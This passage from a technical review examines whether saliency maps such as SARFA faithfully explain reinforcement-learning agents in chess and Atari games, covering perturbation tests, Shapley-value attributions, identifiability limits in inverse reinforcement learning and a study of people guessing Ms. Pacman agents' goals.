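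A further experiment could test whether SARFA's maps act as hints or as explanations. Puri and colleagues show that SARFA produces different maps for the three best moves in a position. In their example, it highlights a pawn on g7 for the queen move that protects the pawn, but not for the other two moves. Researchers could give some players the map for the second-best move. If those players then chose that move more often, the map would be steering them towards whichever move it was computed for. Researchers could also compare SARFA's maps with a diagram in which a strong player had marked a few important pieces by hand. If the diagram helped players as much as SARFA did, the benefit would not depend on access to the engine's values.

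### From a known goal to an unknown one

Chess players already know that Stockfish, like its opponent, aims to win, and in a puzzle they also know that exactly one move is correct. They combine this knowledge with the highlighted pieces to find the move. In a goal-identification test, people have to infer the agent's goal, which is the knowledge that made the saliency map useful in chess.

When SARFA highlights an enemy queen, a chess player can tell from the rules and aim of the game why the queen matters. In Ms. Pacman, a highlighted ghost shows only that the ghost affected the agent's choice. The agent could have been trained to avoid ghosts, to eat them when they are blue, or to lose a life quickly.

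Towers and colleagues point out that most earlier evaluations in explainable reinforcement learning asked people to predict an agent's next action. The chess study is close to that kind of test, since the puzzle's solution is also the engine's next move. They also say that saliency maps can only work if the features the network relies on for a given goal are the ones people consider important for it. This match was likely in the chess puzzles because the engine was strong, it had the same goal as the players, and the experts marked the pieces with the correct move in mind. The same match can't be assumed for an agent that has an unfamiliar goal or plays badly.

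Puri and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of single decisions, such as their maps, "do not provide any direct insights regarding the general behavior of the model" and may not apply in a different situation. An agent's goal shapes its behaviour across all situations, so this warning applies to anyone who tries to infer the goal from one map. One remedy they suggest, but leave for future work, is to show users a set of representative explanations.

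## Whether the highlighted parts are the ones the agent uses

A saliency map can match the judgment of three chess experts and still be wrong about why the engine chose its move. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what drives the agent's output. An unfaithful map misleads even a reader who reasons correctly from it. Faithfulness is hard to test because researchers don't already know which pixels drove a network's choice, which is why they need the map.

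### Errors that come with the method

Puri and colleagues concede the three weaknesses already mentioned: SARFA can create states that never occur in play, gives empty space no score, and scores features one at a time. Each can make a map unfaithful.

Impossible states can distort Q-values. In an extreme case, Huber and colleagues found that their Atari agents sometimes gave a higher value to a completely perturbed screen than to the real one. SARFA changes only a small patch at a time, which should usually distort the Q-values less, but readers can't tell from the map when the distortion is large.

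SARFA can miss the importance of empty space in Atari games as well as in chess. Painting a black circle over an empty black corridor doesn't change the screen, so the corridor's saliency score is zero. Blurring changes the corridor only near the walls. Yet the agent may have chosen its move entirely because Ms. Pacman can escape through that corridor.

Scoring features one at a time can miss the whole reason for a move, as with the two knights protecting b6. Suppose Ms. Pacman can go right, which is worth 2, or left, where there are two ghosts. Either ghost alone would catch her, so removing only one would not make left safe.

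| Ghosts in the left corridor | Q-value of right | Q-value of left | Relative standing of right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Only one of them | 2 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Neither | 2 | 3 | 0.27 |

Removing one ghost changes nothing, so each ghost scores zero. Removing both would make the agent go left, and the pair would score 0.76. The agent goes right only because of the ghosts, but the map leaves them dark. A reader would probably conclude that the agent ignores ghosts, which is what Greydanus and colleagues inferred about their half-trained agents from maps much like this one.

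Interactions between features can also inflate their scores. If an energy pill is valuable only because a ghost is nearby, and the ghost is valuable only because the pill is there, removing either one eliminates the whole benefit, so each gets full credit for it.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey and colleagues tested the explanations of agents' behavior that people draw from saliency maps. Of the 46 published claims they collected, only three came with any further experiment. The researchers used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets the experimenter move objects or change the score. The game then draws the new screen as usual, so the agent sees a normal image rather than a blurred one. They tested maps based on derivatives, on Greydanus and colleagues' blur, and on Iyer and colleagues' object removal. They did not test SARFA,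 although its Atari maps use the same blur.

Their first case came from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball get behind it and destroy many bricks. The tunnel was bright on the maps, which fits a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that were right, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves, but the brightness depended on where the tunnel was on the screen. The tunnel became dimmer when the researchers shifted the bricks to the left and brighter when they shifted them to the right. Mirroring the bricks, ball and paddle together did not restore the pattern.

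The second case used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes altered how much reward the agent earned, often because it died early, but the score stayed about as bright in the maps as before. Across the three kinds of map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness never exceeded 0.29, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation. For the object-based maps, all but one of these correlations are described as insignificant in the paper's main text, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The relationship is weak, but the data do not show that it is absent.

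In Amidar, the maps correctly showed that the agent used the score, which a human player would hardly have guessed. Tampering with the score confirmed this by changing how well the agent played. But the maps could not show how the agent used the score.

In the third case, enemies close to the player seemed brighter, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies. The blur-based maps provided some support for this in ordinary play, where the correlation between distance and brightness ranged from −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent direction, so distance itself had little detectable effect. The researchers had fewer observations for four of the five enemies in this part, so they could have missed a weak effect.

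Huber and colleagues raise an important objection to tests of this kind. When a story fails, either the map was wrong about the agent or the reader misinterpreted a correct map. The Breakout result fits both explanations. The agent may have responded to a gap at one place on the screen, in which case the map was accurate and the reader was wrong to call that "aiming at tunnels".

### Randomised networks and covered screens

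Huber and colleagues ran a test without human readers. They trained DQN agents on Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders and compared five perturbation methods, including SARFA, on 1,000 states from each game.

Huber and colleagues first replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step, they made a new map and measured how similar it was to the original. A map that hardly changes cannot reflect what the network has learned. SARFA passed this test. Greydanus and colleagues' method did poorly when only the output layer was random, even though this layer has the most direct influence on the decision. Using black circles instead of blur made little difference, but the problem largely disappeared when Huber and colleagues replaced the method's formula, which adds up changes over all actions, with one that uses only the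 chosen action. This improvement supports Puri and colleagues' argument that a map should be specific to the chosen action.

The test can expose a method that ignores the network, but passing it shows only that the map depends on the network's parameters. The map can still highlight the wrong objects.

The second test was more demanding. It belongs to a family called *input degradation*, in which researchers perturb the input step by step in the order given by the map and watch the output. Huber and colleagues ran it in reverse:

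1. Cover the whole screen, either in black or with random noise.
2. Uncover the 84 pixels that the map ranks highest, about 1.2% of the screen.
3. Record the agent's output for the action that the map explains.
4. Repeat until the whole screen is visible, and compute the area under the resulting curve.

If the map ranks the right pixels first, the output rises early and the area is large. The researchers used either the Q-value or the *advantage* as the output, and calculated the advantage as the action's Q-value minus the average Q-value of all actions. The advantage is the fairer measure for SARFA because SARFA also compares actions with each other. The next table gives the average area for the advantage, with randomly generated maps as a baseline.

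| Game | Black cover: SARFA with black circles | Black cover: SARFA with blur | Black cover: random map | Noise cover: SARFA with black circles | Noise cover: SARFA with blur | Noise cover: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.06 | −0.74 | 1.12 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.40 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
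| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.89 |

SARFA with black circles beat every other method in three games and came second in Breakout when the cover was black, but its maps did worse than random maps in all four games when the cover was noise. SARFA with blur did better than random maps under both covers, but under noise its lead in Breakout and Space Invaders was small compared with the spread between states.

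So how well SARFA does depends heavily on whether the map and the test perturb the screen in similar ways, and this similarity may explain part of its success under the black cover. The researchers also chose the size of SARFA's circles by how well the maps did on this kind of test, which favours good scores, although they tuned the other methods the same way.

Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that none of the methods identifies the most relevant part of the screen in general. In Pac-Man, however, where the background is black, SARFA with black circles identifies the objects whose presence mattered for the choice between actions. The benchmark reasonably supports using the maps this way.

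SARFA did much worse when the test measured Q-values. With a black cover, it scored 0.83 in Pac-Man and 1.53 in Frostbite. *Occlusion Sensitivity*, which slides a black patch over the screen and records the fall in the chosen action's Q-value, scored 3.08 and 5.65. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at for Pac-Man highlighted the displayed score, though the other methods regularly did. The score helps the agent estimate how much reward to expect but not choose between left and right, so SARFA leaves it dark, as it does the energy pill in the far corner of the maze.

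### Shapley values and what they explain

The two ghosts in the earlier example each scored zero because SARFA never removed them together. *Shapley values*, which come from the theory of cooperative games, solve this by considering every combination of features. If *v(C)* is the output when only the features in the set *C* are known, and *F* is the set of all *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

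$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

This is the average change in *v* when feature *i* is added, over every order in which the features could be added. To apply it to the two ghosts, let *v* be the relative standing of "right". The first ghost added raises *v* from 0.27 to 0.88, and the second changes nothing. Each ghost is first in half of the orders, so each gets half of the 0.61 increase, or about 0.31, and the map would show both.

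Beechey, Smith and Şimşek applied this idea to agents in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023). Their method, SVERL, treats a missing feature as unknown and averages over the states that match the known features. This also helps with SARFA's other two weaknesses. SVERL averages over states that can occur, and it can give credit to an empty square because it treats the square's emptiness as a fact the agent may or may not know.

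They also showed that the choice of *v* matters as much as the averaging. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) sets out three things that one might want to explain:

- *Behaviour* is how the agent acts. The Shapley values divide up the probability of an action.
- *Outcomes* are the consequences of acting that way. The values divide up the return the agent actually gets, taking into account that it would act differently if it could not see a feature.
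- *Predictions* are the agent's estimates of those outcomes. The values divide up a number such as the 6.3 that the agent in the earlier example gave to "right".

A feature of the game can affect the network's prediction, the agent's behaviour or the outcome without affecting all three. In Pac-Man, the displayed score may affect the prediction but not the behaviour. A ghost can matter greatly to the outcome even if it barely changes the prediction, because an agent that could not see the ghost would run into it. Beechey and colleagues show that Shapley values computed from a value function explain the function's predictions, but not how the agent behaves or how well it does.

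By this standard SARFA is a hybrid, because it uses a softmax to turn predictions, the Q-values, into something that resembles behaviour. But a greedy agent simply takes whichever action has the highest Q-value. In the earlier worked examples, a feature scored 0.21 because removing it narrowed the chosen move's lead over the other actions, even though the agent would still have made that move.

Shapley values have drawbacks too. Computing them exactly for thirty chess pieces involves more than a billion combinations, whereas SARFA needs 31 queries, so *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops ways to estimate them. Averaging over realistic states can also credit a feature that the agent never uses if that feature helps predict one it does use. If two ghosts always move together and the agent watches only one, the other's position still predicts what the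 agent will do.

### A theorem about guessing

Shapley values always add up to the total they explain. This seems reassuring, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that it can make attributions useless for a common purpose, which is to infer how a model's output would change if a feature changed. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the scores of all features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some baseline set of inputs:

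$$\sum_{j}\Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline input.

Suppose a reader wants to know whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases slightly, and has only the attribution to go on. Let *sensitivity* be the probability of recognising a falling model, and *specificity* the probability of recognising a rising one, each for the model on which the reader does worst. The theorem states that

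$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip gets each case right half the time, so it already reaches this limit.

A model with one feature shows why. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the model's output at the current input minus its average output over the baseline. Changing the output only at inputs far from the current one can change that average, and so the score, without affecting the model's behaviour nearby. A model whose output rises with the feature near the current input can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls. The proof needs models flexible enough to be changed in this way, which neural networks of moderate size are, and a baseline that includes inputs outside that neighbourhood.

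The theorem concerns the worst case, so explanation methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this by training ten networks on each of several datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing at which direction to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Simpler methods such as derivatives could do better on tabular data, but they were also close to guessing on images.

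SARFA has neither property, as two small calculations show:

- It is not complete. In the example with the two ghosts, the scores add up to zero, although removing both ghosts lowers the standing of "right" by 0.61. Using the Q-value as the output does not help, because a feature that lowers all Q-values equally also scores zero.
- It is not linear. Suppose an agent has two actions, and two dots each add 1 to the Q-value of the chosen action while the other action is worth 0. Each dot scores 0.26. If there were only one dot, it would score 0.38. The harmonic mean is not the only cause, since the softmax already makes Δp 0.15 in one case and 0.23 in the other.

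The theorem therefore does not apply to SARFA, but that doesn't show that SARFA is reliable.

A better argument for SARFA is that it queries the agent directly. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then doing this, many times if necessary. Δp measures whether removing one piece would make the agent favour the chosen action less relative to the others. It doesn't show what would happen if the piece stood one square further away, or if a second piece were also missing, so a reader who uses the map to answer those questions is guessing.

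### Checking maps against what agents do

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined saliency maps with the kind of intervention that Atrey and colleagues had called for. They added up the saliency of each object's pixels and averaged the totals over the same 50 screens throughout training, so any change in the averages had to come from the network. Most of their maps used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs. They repeated the main analyses with other methods.

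In Breakout, DQN and a variant called QR-DQN ended up with about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20% for two other learning algorithms, A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played much as before. Changing the score display and the wall, which had little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is good evidence of faithfulness, because the saliency maps correctly indicated which change would hurt which agents.

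They also built a version of Pong with a second ball that gave no reward. The agents' maps still assigned this ball some saliency, and in controlled trials the agents sometimes went after it. During training, saliency moved from the displayed scores to the balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and finally, as play improved, to the agent's own paddle.

These results are more encouraging than those of Atrey and colleagues, but they are averages over many screens and several agents, so they do not show that any particular map is accurate. Beylier and colleagues also did not test SARFA.

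A saliency map that is accurate for one agent may be wrong for another agent with the same goal. Breakout agents trained with QR-DQN, A2C and PPO on the same reward reached similar scores but relied on different parts of the screen. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for features that carry overlapping information. Equally good models can rely on such features to different degrees, so no ranking can be faithful to every model, stay the same across models and put all the features in order.

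*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) uses a stricter test, though its explanations point to past experiences instead of parts of the input. The agent drives a simulated car and stores its Q-values in a table, so the researchers can delete an experience from the training log and replay the rest exactly. They compared the trained agent with versions trained without its bad experiences or without the penalties for them. They examined 47 decisions where the agent and one of these versions chose different actions shortly before that version failed. For each decision, they searched for the smallest set of bad experiences that explained the difference. In 46 cases, removing the set or cancelling its penalties made the agent switch to the failing version's action. The set typically contained a single experience.

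The search looked for sets of experiences whose removal would change the decision, so a high success rate is partly due to how the sets were chosen. In the more informative control, removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed the decision, although this is expected when the Q-values are stored in a table.

Researchers could test SARFA similarly with a program like Toybox. They would remove the brightest object on the saliency map from the game itself, check whether the agent changes its action, and compare the result with what happens when they remove a dark object of the same kind.

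## How much one action can reveal about a goal

Even if a saliency map correctly shows which ghost determined the agent's move, the reader still has to infer the agent's goal from that one move. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the general problem of finding the reward function behind an agent's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and encountered a difficulty they called degeneracy, which is that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal.

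### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward function that gives the same reward in every state fits any behaviour, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this trivial case from two other causes of ambiguity. One is the choice of units. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to every state, never changes which actions are best, so no experiment could detect the change. The more serious cause is a lack of evidence, because two reward functions may lead to different behaviour only in situations the observer has not seen.

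The Ms. Pacman goals "survive" and "lose a life" look like constant rewards, but they lead to opposite behaviour because the reward stops when the agent dies. If the agent kept receiving the same reward after dying, the timing of its death would not affect its total reward.

Some ambiguity remains even for an observer who sees the agent in every state and knows exactly how often it takes each action. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), such an observer can recover the reward only up to a change of the form

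$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s')\right]$$

where *s′* is the next state and Φ is any bounded function that assigns a number to each state. The added terms cancel over a course of play, because each step adds back what the step before it subtracted. Only the Φ of the starting state remains, and it is the same whatever the agent does.

For example, let Φ count the dots eaten so far, with γ = 0.99. Instead of getting 1 for each dot, the agent now gets 0.01 at every step for every dot it has ever eaten, and these rewards continue after the game ends. The discounted rewards for one dot add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, so the agent plays exactly as before. A person might describe the first goal as "eat dots" and the second as "have eaten many dots", but watching the agent could never show which is right.

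A single action narrows the possibilities far less than a full policy does. For a full policy π, Amin and Singh restate a theorem of Ng and Russell: the policy is optimal for a reward *R* exactly when

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

*R* lists the reward of each state, $P_a$ contains the probabilities of moving between states under action *a*, and $P_\pi$ contains the same probabilities under the policy. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state under the policy. Each line of the inequality concerns one state, and requires the policy's action to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those that action *a* leads to. An observer who knows the whole policy has such a line for every state and every alternative action, but one who has seen a single action knows only what the agent does in one state. That observer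 can rule out a reward function only if no policy that is optimal for it takes the observed action in that state.

Suppose an agent playing Ms. Pacman is at a crossroads where four equally long corridors lead to four different objects, and it can collect only one. If it goes for the energy pill, the pill is worth at least as much to it as any of the others. The move does not show how the agent ranks the other three, or whether the pill is worth slightly more or a hundred times more.

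Amin and Singh propose changing the environment and observing the agent again. Blocking the pill's corridor would reveal the agent's next choice. Lengthening the corridor would reveal how much the agent prefers the pill. If the agent switches to another object once the detour reaches about 70 steps, the pill is worth about twice as much to it as that object, since 0.99 to the power of 70 is about 0.5. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) reaches a similar result by varying the agent. For a class of control problems with quadratic rewards, observing two agents with the same reward but different discount factors can determine that reward up to a constant. A single-action explanation covers only one agent in one environment, so it doesn't allow either comparison.

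Without such experiments, researchers have to add assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) still treats rewards that fail to separate good behaviour from bad as the main problem. Its method compares the observed agents with a policy known or assumed to be much worse, then selects the remaining candidate reward under which the agents outperform that policy by the most.

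### The best possible guesser

Goal identification removes most of this ambiguity by offering a short list of goals. The best score anyone could get on such a test after seeing only the agent's action is the upper limit for explanations that state only the next action.

Imagine a guesser who has a copy of all four Ms. Pacman agents and can look up what each would do on any screen. Before seeing the action, the guesser considers the four goals equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the probability of goal *g* after the agent takes action *a* in state *s*:

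$$P(g\mid s,a)=\frac{P(a\mid s,g)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(a\mid s,g')\,P(g')}$$

A greedy agent always takes the same action in the same state, so P(a | s, g) is 1 if the agent with goal *g* would take that action and 0 if not. If only one of the four agents would go left, "left" identifies its goal with certainty. If two would, each has a probability of one half. The guesser picks the most probable goal, and the average accuracy in that state is

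$$\sum_a \max_g P(a\mid s,g)\,P(g)=\frac{\text{number of distinct actions}}{4}$$

because every action that at least one agent would take contributes a quarter.

| What the four agents do | Distinct actions | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All act alike | 1 | 25% |
| Three act alike, or they form two pairs | 2 | 50% |
| Two act alike and the others each differ | 3 | 75% |
| All act differently | 4 | 100% |

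Computer security researchers use the same calculation to measure how much a system's output reveals about a secret. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) applies it to an attacker who gets one guess at the secret. In *F-BLEAU* (2019), the baseline is an attacker who sees no output and always guesses the most likely secret. This baseline corresponds to chance level in goal identification.

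The guesser has to know the agents as well as their goals. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that when several actions are equally good, any mixture of them is optimal, so the reward does not determine what the agent does. A trained network still picks one of them, perhaps because of a tiny difference between two Q-values. A guesser with copies of the networks can use that difference even though it has nothing to do with the goal.

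### Shared actions in the Ms. Pacman study

The study by Towers and colleagues generated explanations for all four agents on each of 20 screens, giving 80 combinations of screen and goal. Towers later checked how often the agents agreed and found "a common optimal action for nine" of the screens, "of which five were for Eat Dots and Survival". It is unclear from this wording how many agents shared the action on the other four screens.

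Suppose that exactly two agents agreed on each of the nine screens, and that all four acted differently on the other eleven. The best possible accuracy is then

$$\frac{11\times 1 + 9\times 0.75}{20} = 0.8875$$

or about 89%. The ideal guesser would be certain of the goal in 62 of the 80 combinations and would get half of the remaining 18 right.

The ceiling is lower under other readings. It falls to about 79% if all four agents took the same action on the four screens that Towers does not describe further. Even if all four took the same action on all nine screens and only two different actions on each of the others, which is more pessimistic than Towers's wording suggests, the ceiling would be about 39%. Participants who saw only a sentence stating the next action scored 28.7%, so under any of these readings they did not use all the information it gave them.

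The dots and survival agents often agreed, which makes sense because an agent has to avoid ghosts both to survive and to keep eating dots. Gyevnar and Towers recommend building goal-identification tests from reward functions that do not overlap, but agents with different rewards can still need to do some of the same things to earn them.

### What a person would have to know

An ordinary reader has no copies of the agents to run, so for each goal on the list, they have to imagine what an agent with that goal would do on this screen and compare that with what the actual agent did. In terms of Bayes' rule, the reader has to estimate P(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s given goal g, from their own understanding of the game.

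Suppose Ms. Pacman has an energy pill to her right and a ghost to her left, and according to the explanation she will go right. The table shows one reader's invented estimates.

| Goal | Estimated chance of going right | Probability after seeing "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 0.5 | 22% |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 0.9 | 39% |
| Survive | 0.8 | 35% |
| Lose a life | 0.1 | 4% |

The reader chooses "eat energy pills and ghosts" but should not be very confident. If going left is the only alternative and the estimates are correct, the reader will be right 45% of the time at this junction, close to the 50% that the ideal guesser achieves with two distinct actions.

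The estimates can easily be wrong, though. Ms. Pacman eats a blue ghost on contact and survives, so, as Towers explains, an agent trained to lose a life should keep away from blue ghosts until they return to normal. A reader who assumes that this agent always runs towards ghosts may well see it turn away from a blue one and answer "survive", even though the action was useful evidence about its goal.

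Towers and colleagues found a hint that some participants did try to imagine the agents' behaviour. Among answers based only on the stated action, correct ones tended to take longer than incorrect ones (p = 0.029). The researchers suggest that these participants used the time to consider how the action might serve each goal. However, they ran the same test for each of the four explanations, and only the stated action gave a p-value below 0.05. If answer times were unrelated to accuracy, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.029 would be about 11%, treating the tests as independent.

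### What a saliency map adds

A SARFA map cannot lower the ideal guesser's accuracy, because the guesser can ignore it, and in principle it could raise that accuracy a great deal. With copies of the four networks, the guesser could compute a SARFA map from each one and see which matches the map in the explanation. Two different networks would almost never produce exactly the same map, so the guesser could identify the agent nearly every time, even if all four agents were about to move right.

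A guesser could recognise which network made a map and look up that network's goal. But networks trained for the same goal can rely on different parts of the screen, as Beylier and colleagues' Breakout agents did. To infer the goal of an unfamiliar network from its map, a reader would have to know what the maps of networks trained for each goal usually highlight.

Which parts of the screen an agent's network will use is harder to imagine than how the agent would move. The rules of Ms. Pacman give a reader some idea of what an agent trying to survive should do next, but they do not determine which parts of the screen its network will use.

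Since a bright ghost fits several goals, the map is most informative when the reader also knows the direction of the move. Suppose an ordinary ghost is bright:

- If the agent moves towards it, "lose a life" is the natural answer.
- If the agent moves away, any of the other three goals would fit, since all three require staying alive.

Moving towards a blue ghost suggests the goal "eat energy pills and ghosts", while moving away from it could suggest "lose a life". Both inferences depend on the map being faithful and the agent playing sensibly.

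A reader who misunderstands what the maps highlight can identify goals less accurately than one who guesses at random. Suppose the survival agent's maps always highlight energy pills, which it uses for protection, and the maps of the agent trained to eat pills and ghosts always highlight ghosts. The maps would distinguish the two goals perfectly, but a reader who took highlighted pills as a sign of the eating goal and highlighted ghosts as a sign of the survival goal would choose the wrong goal every time.

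### Inferring goals from whole paths

People can be good at inferring goals when they see more of the behaviour and know how each goal would affect it. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people's judgments follow the ideal guesser's Bayesian calculation. In their model, an agent incurs a small penalty for each movement until it reaches its goal, so it tends to take short routes, though it sometimes takes a worse step.

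In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with three possible destinations marked A, B and C. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap the alien could pass through. Each of the 99 animations paused before the alien arrived, and the participants rated how likely each destination was. The trail of earlier movements stayed on the screen.

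The researchers compared the average ratings with several versions of the model. A version in which the alien occasionally changes its goal fitted best, with a correlation of 0.97. People were usually uncertain at the start of a path. When the route so far was equally efficient for A and B, they rated the two similarly, as the ideal guesser does when two agents share an action.

A much simpler rule, which looks only at the alien's last movement, did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.96, but in most of the animations the last movement and the whole path suggested the same goal. They differed when the alien went around a wall that had a gap in it and its latest steps fitted both A and B. People rated A nearly twice as likely, because going through the gap would have been the quicker way to B. The last-movement rule rated the two goals about equal.

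Two further experiments made the earlier movements matter more:

| Task | Participants | Best model's correlation | Last-movement rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the goal at an earlier point after seeing the rest of the path | 16 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Predict a route from a new starting point after seeing one to four paths | 23 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

In the prediction task, some aliens detoured through the same spot from several starting points. With each new path, people became more confident that the alien meant to visit that spot and would do so again.

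These correlations measure how closely people's ratings match the model, not how often people are right. The participants had a great advantage over someone reading an explanation of a Ms. Pacman agent. Each goal was a visible place, they knew from the instructions that the aliens were heading for goals, and anyone can work out a short route to a place. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their model depends on such background knowledge and recommend testing whether people have it. The good results for the last-movement rule are consistent with this, since one movement can reveal a lot to someone who knows how each goal would make the agent move.

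Seeing more moves would help in Ms. Pacman too. Under the interpretation that gives the 89% ceiling, the dots and survival agents agree on five of the 20 screens. If agreement on one screen were independent of agreement on another, they would agree on three in a row less than 2% of the time, so an ideal guesser could soon tell them apart. More moves would also help a reader who has only rough estimates. In the example with the pill and the ghost, going right was 1.6 times as likely for the survival agent as for the dots agent. Five independent choices with the same ratio would make "survive" about ten times as likely as "eat dots".

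Consecutive steps along one corridor are not independent choices, so a useful sample of play would have to include several junctions. Of the four explanations in the study, only the Dataset Similarity Explanation (DSE) showed a sequence of moves. It was a video of what the agent did after a similar situation earlier in its recorded play. Participants were most accurate with DSE, choosing the correct goal 53.0% of the time.

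## The experiment in which people guessed agents' goals

The 53.0% comes from an experiment that Towers described in a doctoral thesis in June 2025. Towers and colleagues published a shorter account that October. They modelled the experiment on debugging, where a developer has to work out what an unfamiliar agent is trying to do.

### The agents and the screens

The researchers wanted four goals that anyone could understand and that would lead to visibly different play. They included "lose a life" because a developer also needs to recognise an agent that does something no human player would want.

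Each of the four DQN agents trained for 10 million steps on its own reward function. Two of the goals concern how long Ms. Pacman lives, so a game ended as soon as she lost her first life. The agent rewarded for energy pills and ghosts can't earn any more reward once it has eaten all four pills and the ghosts have changed back, so its game stopped 500 steps after the fourth pill. Ms. Pacman always starts in the same position, and the "lose a life" agent would encounter few other situations if it died quickly, so an ordinary agent played the first 100 to 400 steps before the agent in training took over.

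The researchers then chose 20 screens to ask about. A common method is to rank screens by *importance*, the gap between the best and worst Q-values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If the gap is large, a wrong move does more harm, so the agent's choice is worth explaining. But the most important screens can look nearly identical. Towers therefore picked screens one at a time, multiplying each candidate's importance by its distance from the screens already chosen. Compared with ranking by importance alone, this lowered the average importance from 0.476 to 0.408 and raised the average distance from 0.162 to 0.296.

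The method may have made the task harder. In Ms. Pacman, a wrong move is often damaging because a ghost is close, and three of the four agents then have the same reason to run away.

The researchers took five screens from each agent's play and generated explanations for all four agents on every screen. Each screen appeared with every goal, so participants could not work out the goal from the screen alone. However, in 60 of the 80 combinations, the agent had not reached that screen through its own play. Some of those situations may have been rare in its training, which would make its Q-values less reliable.

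### What the participants did

The 100 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. All lived in North America or the UK, spoke English as their first language and had at least finished secondary school. Each received £5, and the whole survey took a median of 14 minutes and 8 seconds.

The survey first explained the task and asked two questions to check that people had understood it. It removed only those who got both wrong. Participants then worked through the four explanations in random order. For each one, they read a description, answered a question about what the explanation does and guessed the agent's goal on four screens. They also rated their confidence in each answer, and a hidden timer recorded how long they took.

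The study combined 80 pairings of screen and goal with four kinds of explanation, making 320 different questions. Each participant answered 16, for a total of 1,600 answers, or about five per question. Every screen came with an explanation, so the study did not directly measure how well people guess goals without one.

### What each explanation showed

OAD, the sentence stating the agent's next move, was the simplest explanation and, according to Towers, the only one that stated what the agent intended to do. The SARFA explanation was a heat map laid over the screen, with the most influential areas in red. It was at a disadvantage because it did not show which way the agent was about to move.

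The other two explanations look further ahead. Dataset Similarity Explanation (DSE) relies on the idea that an agent whose training has finished should behave similarly in similar situations. It needs a recording of the agent's past play and an *encoder* E, a function that turns a screen into a short list of numbers. To explain a new screen ô, it finds the recorded screen whose numbers are closest:

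$$i^{*} = \arg\min_i \lVert E(o_i) - E(\hat o)\rVert_2$$

It then plays the recording from that point. To show a second possible future, it excludes the screens around the first match and searches again. In an earlier survey, Towers showed people two such clips, each lasting 50 steps, or five seconds.

For the goal experiment, the encoder compressed the activity inside the agent's network to 16 numbers. Two screens therefore counted as similar if the network responded to them similarly, even if they looked different to a person. The clip comes from real play, so it never contains the impossible screens that SARFA can create. However, it shows what happened after a similar situation, and a small difference, such as whether a ghost is about to stop being blue, could change what the agent does next.

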